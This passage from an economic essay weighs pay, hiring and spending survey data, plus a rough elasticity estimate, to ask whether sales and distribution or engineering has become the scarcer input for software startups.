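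Part of that rise is recovery. Dowd and Neville note that the average new grant across all startup employees shrank by nearly half in the year to late 2023. If AI engineers' grants at the smallest startups fell by as much, a 59% rise would still leave them about 20% below their old level. Teams are also smaller, so fewer people share the equity set aside for employees and each gets a larger grant. Neither point explains why AI engineers gained almost three times as much as other employees.

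One kind of building skill, AI engineering, has become more expensive. Ravio's *The AI compensation and talent trends shaping the job market in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells pay benchmarks, finds that AI engineers below management level earn 5% to 16% more than software engineers of the same rank. In its survey of about 140 pay and personnel managers, 27% paid extra for AI engineers and 12% for other software engineers. Outside startups, Payscale's *The state of the tech job market 2025* (2025) found that developers' wage growth was slowing, but base pay for account executives, the salespeople who close deals, had fallen, so pay had not shifted in favour of selling.

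The difficulty of filling a job can also indicate scarcity. Westmark (2026), in *The State of Startup Hiring*, analysed 32,000 hires, mostly from 2025, at more than 1,200 venture-backed startups that use Ashby's recruiting software. Startups interviewed 18 applicants for each technical hire and 13 for each business hire. For office jobs, candidates accepted 70% of technical offers and 80% of business offers. The lower acceptance rate suggests that engineers had more good alternatives, though the extra interviews may just mean that companies test engineers more carefully.

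### Fewer salespeople, paid more

Ravio's *What every startup can learn from AI-native hiring* compared AI-first startups with others at Series A and B in August 2025. The AI-first companies had a median of 73 employees, against 98 at the others, and their sales and marketing teams were especially lean. Yet their median salary in commercial roles was 50% higher, the largest gap in any department. The higher pay suggests that these companies badly wanted a few very good salespeople, though headcount alone would suggest that they cared less about selling.

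Most of that 50% probably reflects whom they hired. When Ravio compared people in the same role, at the same level and in the same country in 2026, AI companies paid 8.7% more in commercial roles, 10.2% more in engineering and 11.0% more in marketing. The two analyses cover different companies, but a fall from 50% to 8.7% is hard to explain unless the startups in the earlier analysis employed more senior people or hired in more expensive places. The matched premiums are too similar to suggest that either building or distribution is scarcer.

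Dowd and Neville found a clearer difference. AI companies paid a larger premium for sales and marketing staff than for AI engineers. The sales and marketing premium went to typical employees as well as the best-paid, whereas the typical AI engineer earned slightly more at companies not built around AI. This is the strongest pay evidence for distribution, but it compares companies at one moment, so it can't show that salespeople have become more valuable over time. They attribute the premium to the difficulty of explaining new and highly technical products, so some of it rewards technical understanding.

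Pay comparisons within a company heavily favour engineers. *The Startup Employee Equity Report 2026* (2026), by Equitybee, a firm that helps employees pay for their stock options, examined more than 9,000 grants. Within the same company, new engineers received 2.07 times as much equity as new salespeople, and marketers received 1.26 times as much as salespeople. Companies may give salespeople less equity because they pay them commission instead. Engineers already had an advantage in October 2023, when *Startup payroll* (Walker, 2023) found that engineering and product were the only departments with a larger share of startups' payroll than of their staff.

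Evidence from product managers is mixed on whether judgement is the scarce input. Their pay has kept pace with engineers' since 2023 in Walker's comparison, and Equitybee finds that they receive slightly more equity. But SignalFire's figures imply that startups' ratio of product hires to engineering hires has fallen by about 5% since 2019. Startups may instead be asking engineers to decide what to build, in which case some of the engineers' higher pay is for their judgement.

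### Engineers who work with customers

Some job titles also cover both building and selling. A forward-deployed engineer works inside a customer's business, connecting the product to its systems and fixing what goes wrong. Pave's *Hot Jobs Index* (2026), based on more than 9,000 companies, ranks this as the second-fastest-rising job in the third quarter, behind AI engineering, while general marketing jobs are among those declining. The index tracks shares of hiring and headcount, not pay.

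Most hiring data would count such a person as an engineer, although much of the job is persuading a customer to adopt the product and stay. ICONIQ describes a company that needed to look after 2,000 new accounts. It hired two engineers to build an AI system for the job rather than hiring ten customer-success managers. Hiring data would show that company shifting from distribution to building, although it spent the money on keeping customers. Data on engineers' hiring therefore understate how much effort startups put into distribution.

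Payscale found that technology companies favoured sales engineers, who combine selling with technical knowledge, while pay for more routine sales jobs dipped. This suggests that the most valuable people may be those who have both skills.

### How companies divide their spending

Spending surveys include costs that salary data leave out, such as commission, adverts and software. SaaS Capital, which lends to software companies, and Aleph, which sells finance software, both published surveys comparing spending with the year before.

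| Survey | Research and development, share of revenue | Sales and marketing, share of revenue | Sales and marketing per dollar of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaS Capital, 2025 to 2026 | 22% to 22% | 21% to 23% | $0.95 to $1.05 |
| Aleph, 2024 to 2025 | 35% to 27% | 37% to 35% | $1.06 to $1.30 |

SaaS Capital's *2026 Spending Benchmarks for Private B2B SaaS Companies* (2026) had more than 1,000 respondents in March 2026. The change in spending came entirely from selling costs, which rose from 13% to 15% of annual recurring revenue, while marketing stayed at 8%. These figures are medians, so adding them gives only an approximate total for sales and marketing. Aleph's *What's the median R&D as % of revenue for SaaS?* (2026) uses Benchmarkit's latest survey, in which 192 companies answered the question about development. In that survey, the change came mainly from lower spending on development.

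The surveys show the same shift towards selling but give different reasons for it. Aleph credits AI-assisted engineering and tighter control of headcount. AI coding tools can't be the whole explanation, because administrative costs also fell, from 24% to 17% of revenue over three years. Companies were trying to become profitable and cut spending in several places.

If cheaper building did cause the tilt, it gives some information about how easily one input can replace the other. In the earlier formula, spending on building relative to distribution changes in proportion to

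(price of building / price of distribution)^(1−σ)

When building gets cheaper, its share of spending falls only if σ is below 1. If σ were above 1, companies would buy so much more building that its share would rise. If the price of building fell by 23%, as labour cost per release did in the GitHub study, the SaaS Capital figures imply a σ of about 0.65 and the Aleph figures imply about 0.2. These estimates are very rough, since the 23% describes a different group of developers over a longer period, but both are below 1, as the founders' argument requires.

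With σ below 1, engineers' relative pay should also have fallen, but it did not. The boom in AI products may have raised demand for engineers enough to outweigh the effect. AI has also made salespeople more productive. In ICONIQ's survey, companies whose sales and marketing staff used AI heavily won $640,000 of net new yearly revenue per person in those departments, compared with $370,000 at companies that used it little. Better-run companies may adopt AI sooner, however, which could explain some of the gap.

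In Aleph's figures, companies growing by more than 50% a year spent 33% of revenue on development, and those growing by less than 10% spent about 26%. The difference suggests that cutting development too far could slow growth, but it doesn't show that the spending caused the growth, because small companies both grow faster and spend a larger share of revenue on development.

### Which readings the figures fit

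The spending data support the claim that distribution is a growing share of software companies' operating costs, at least for the past year. But the data come from established companies with revenue, and a startup with three employees and no customers may divide its spending very differently.

The evidence gives much less support to the claim that distribution now limits growth more than building does. If one more salesperson had become worth more relative to one more engineer, startups should have raised salespeople's relative pay, but between 2023 and early 2026 they seem to have done the reverse. However, startups compete for engineers with Google and the AI laboratories, so an engineer's salary reflects scarcity across the whole industry. A startup could be desperate for customers and still have to pay more for its engineers. Relative pay is therefore evidence against a general shift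 in the market for workers, but a shift could still have happened in particular kinds of startup, most likely those that sell new AI products to large businesses.

Wages can't show whether distribution gives a company a lasting advantage, because they measure only what employers can hire. How founders split equity might be better evidence. A founder who brings a large following to a company can bargain for a bigger stake, as a founder who could build the product could before. If distribution has become scarcer than building skill, the selling founder's share should have grown since 2024 in companies where one founder builds and the other sells.
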